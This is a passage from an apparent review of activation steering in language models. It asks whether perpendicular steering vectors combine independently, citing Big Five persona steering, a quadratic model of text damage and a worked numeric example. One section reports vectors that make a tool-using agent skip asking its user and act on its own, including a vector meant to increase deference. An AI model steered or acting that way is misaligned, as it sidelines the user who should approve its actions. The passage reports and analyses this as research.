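Researchers often check whether vectors are at right angles before combining them, because they believe such vectors act independently. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be a prerequisite for combining vectors. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality traits, a standard scheme in psychology, and describe them as approximately at right angles. They then steered a model with sums of these vectors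 and gave it a personality questionnaire rewritten as everyday situations.

Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. This is a rather easy test, because the model's replies already scored 91 out of 100 for compassion in a separate test without steering. Adding "outgoing" and subtracting "compassionate" is more convincing, since extraversion stayed high while agreeableness fell. Feng and colleagues found some overlaps between traits, such as "nervous" and "careless", but report that the resulting side effects were predictable.

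By contrast, Bhandari and colleagues concluded that steering directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another geometrically, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026). The disagreement may be one of degree, because one group may call two directions approximately perpendicular while another counts the same overlap as dependence.

Even vectors at right angles to each other can change the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made five vectors for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.09. Yap steered with one vector at a time in 50 scenarios. The effects are in Cohen's $d$, where 1 means a change as large as the typical spread of the scores.

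| Vector | Not asking the user | Using other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Willingness to take risks | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, including the one meant to make it more deferential. Yap concludes that they mostly change one underlying disposition, which is whether to act or ask. The vectors differed in the kind of action they produced. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

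Several things weaken this as evidence against right angles. The five vectors come from four layers. Only the vectors for tools and risk share a layer, so theirs is the only cosine with a clear meaning. It was −0.065, and both vectors still reduced asking. The measure also counts any scenario in which the model never asks, even if it does nothing at all. The vectors for persistence and risk mainly suppressed activity, so their large scores in the first column partly reflect a model that had stopped working properly.

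Still, a linear account predicts this result. If later layers respond to the direction $(0.7, 0.7)$, adding either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ changes the behaviour by 0.7, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. This is also why cosine similarity was a poor predictor of side effects.

The results with gates also suggest that low overlap is not enough for vectors to combine well. Gurgurov and colleagues' vectors had low cosine similarity with one another, but simply adding them still scored far below prompting. Making vectors perpendicular can help when they overlap heavily, because it keeps one from dominating the others, but they may still need different strengths when combined than when used alone.

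### Why readings add while texts fail

When Mueller and colleagues measured concepts with probes, the effects of two features added up almost perfectly. But sums of steering vectors often work poorly in generated text. Both findings can be true, because a linear probe and a reader respond to different things. The explanation below is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested the same vectors with both probes and generated text.

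The effects of several steering vectors can add up exactly and still produce an unwanted result. In the therapy example, the effects on warmth added up almost perfectly, and the chatbot became colder. The more controls someone uses, the more side effects add up.

Damage to the text, however, need not add up at all. For small pushes it is roughly a quadratic function of the push, $\tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v$, where $H$ is a table of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each pair of directions. For two vectors together,

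$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1+v_2)^\top H\,(v_1+v_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}v_1^\top H v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_2^\top H v_2 + v_1^\top H v_2.$$

The last term is an interaction that a linear probe can't register. It can be large even for vectors at right angles. In two invented dimensions, let

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each vector alone causes 1 unit of damage, and the two together cause 3. Their effects on a linear probe's score for its concept would still add exactly, whatever the probe's fixed weights.

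Errors can also accumulate as a model writes a reply. A probe reads one activation, but when a model writes 200 tokens, each depends on the ones before it, so one bad token can derail the rest. Suppose a single vector gives each token a 0.2% chance of derailing the reply. Then 67% of replies would come through intact. With two such vectors, 45% would if the risks added up to 0.4% per token, and 30% would if the risk tripled to 0.6%, as the damage did in the example above.

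Deng's measurements come closest to comparing what a probe would detect with how the model behaves. With all three vectors added at full strength, the final activation still had a cosine of about 0.4 with each of them, so a probe along those directions might well have detected empathy, accountability and minimalism, but the model could no longer predict ordinary text. A direct test would compare probe readings with graded replies at the same strengths, first for each of two vectors alone and then for both together.
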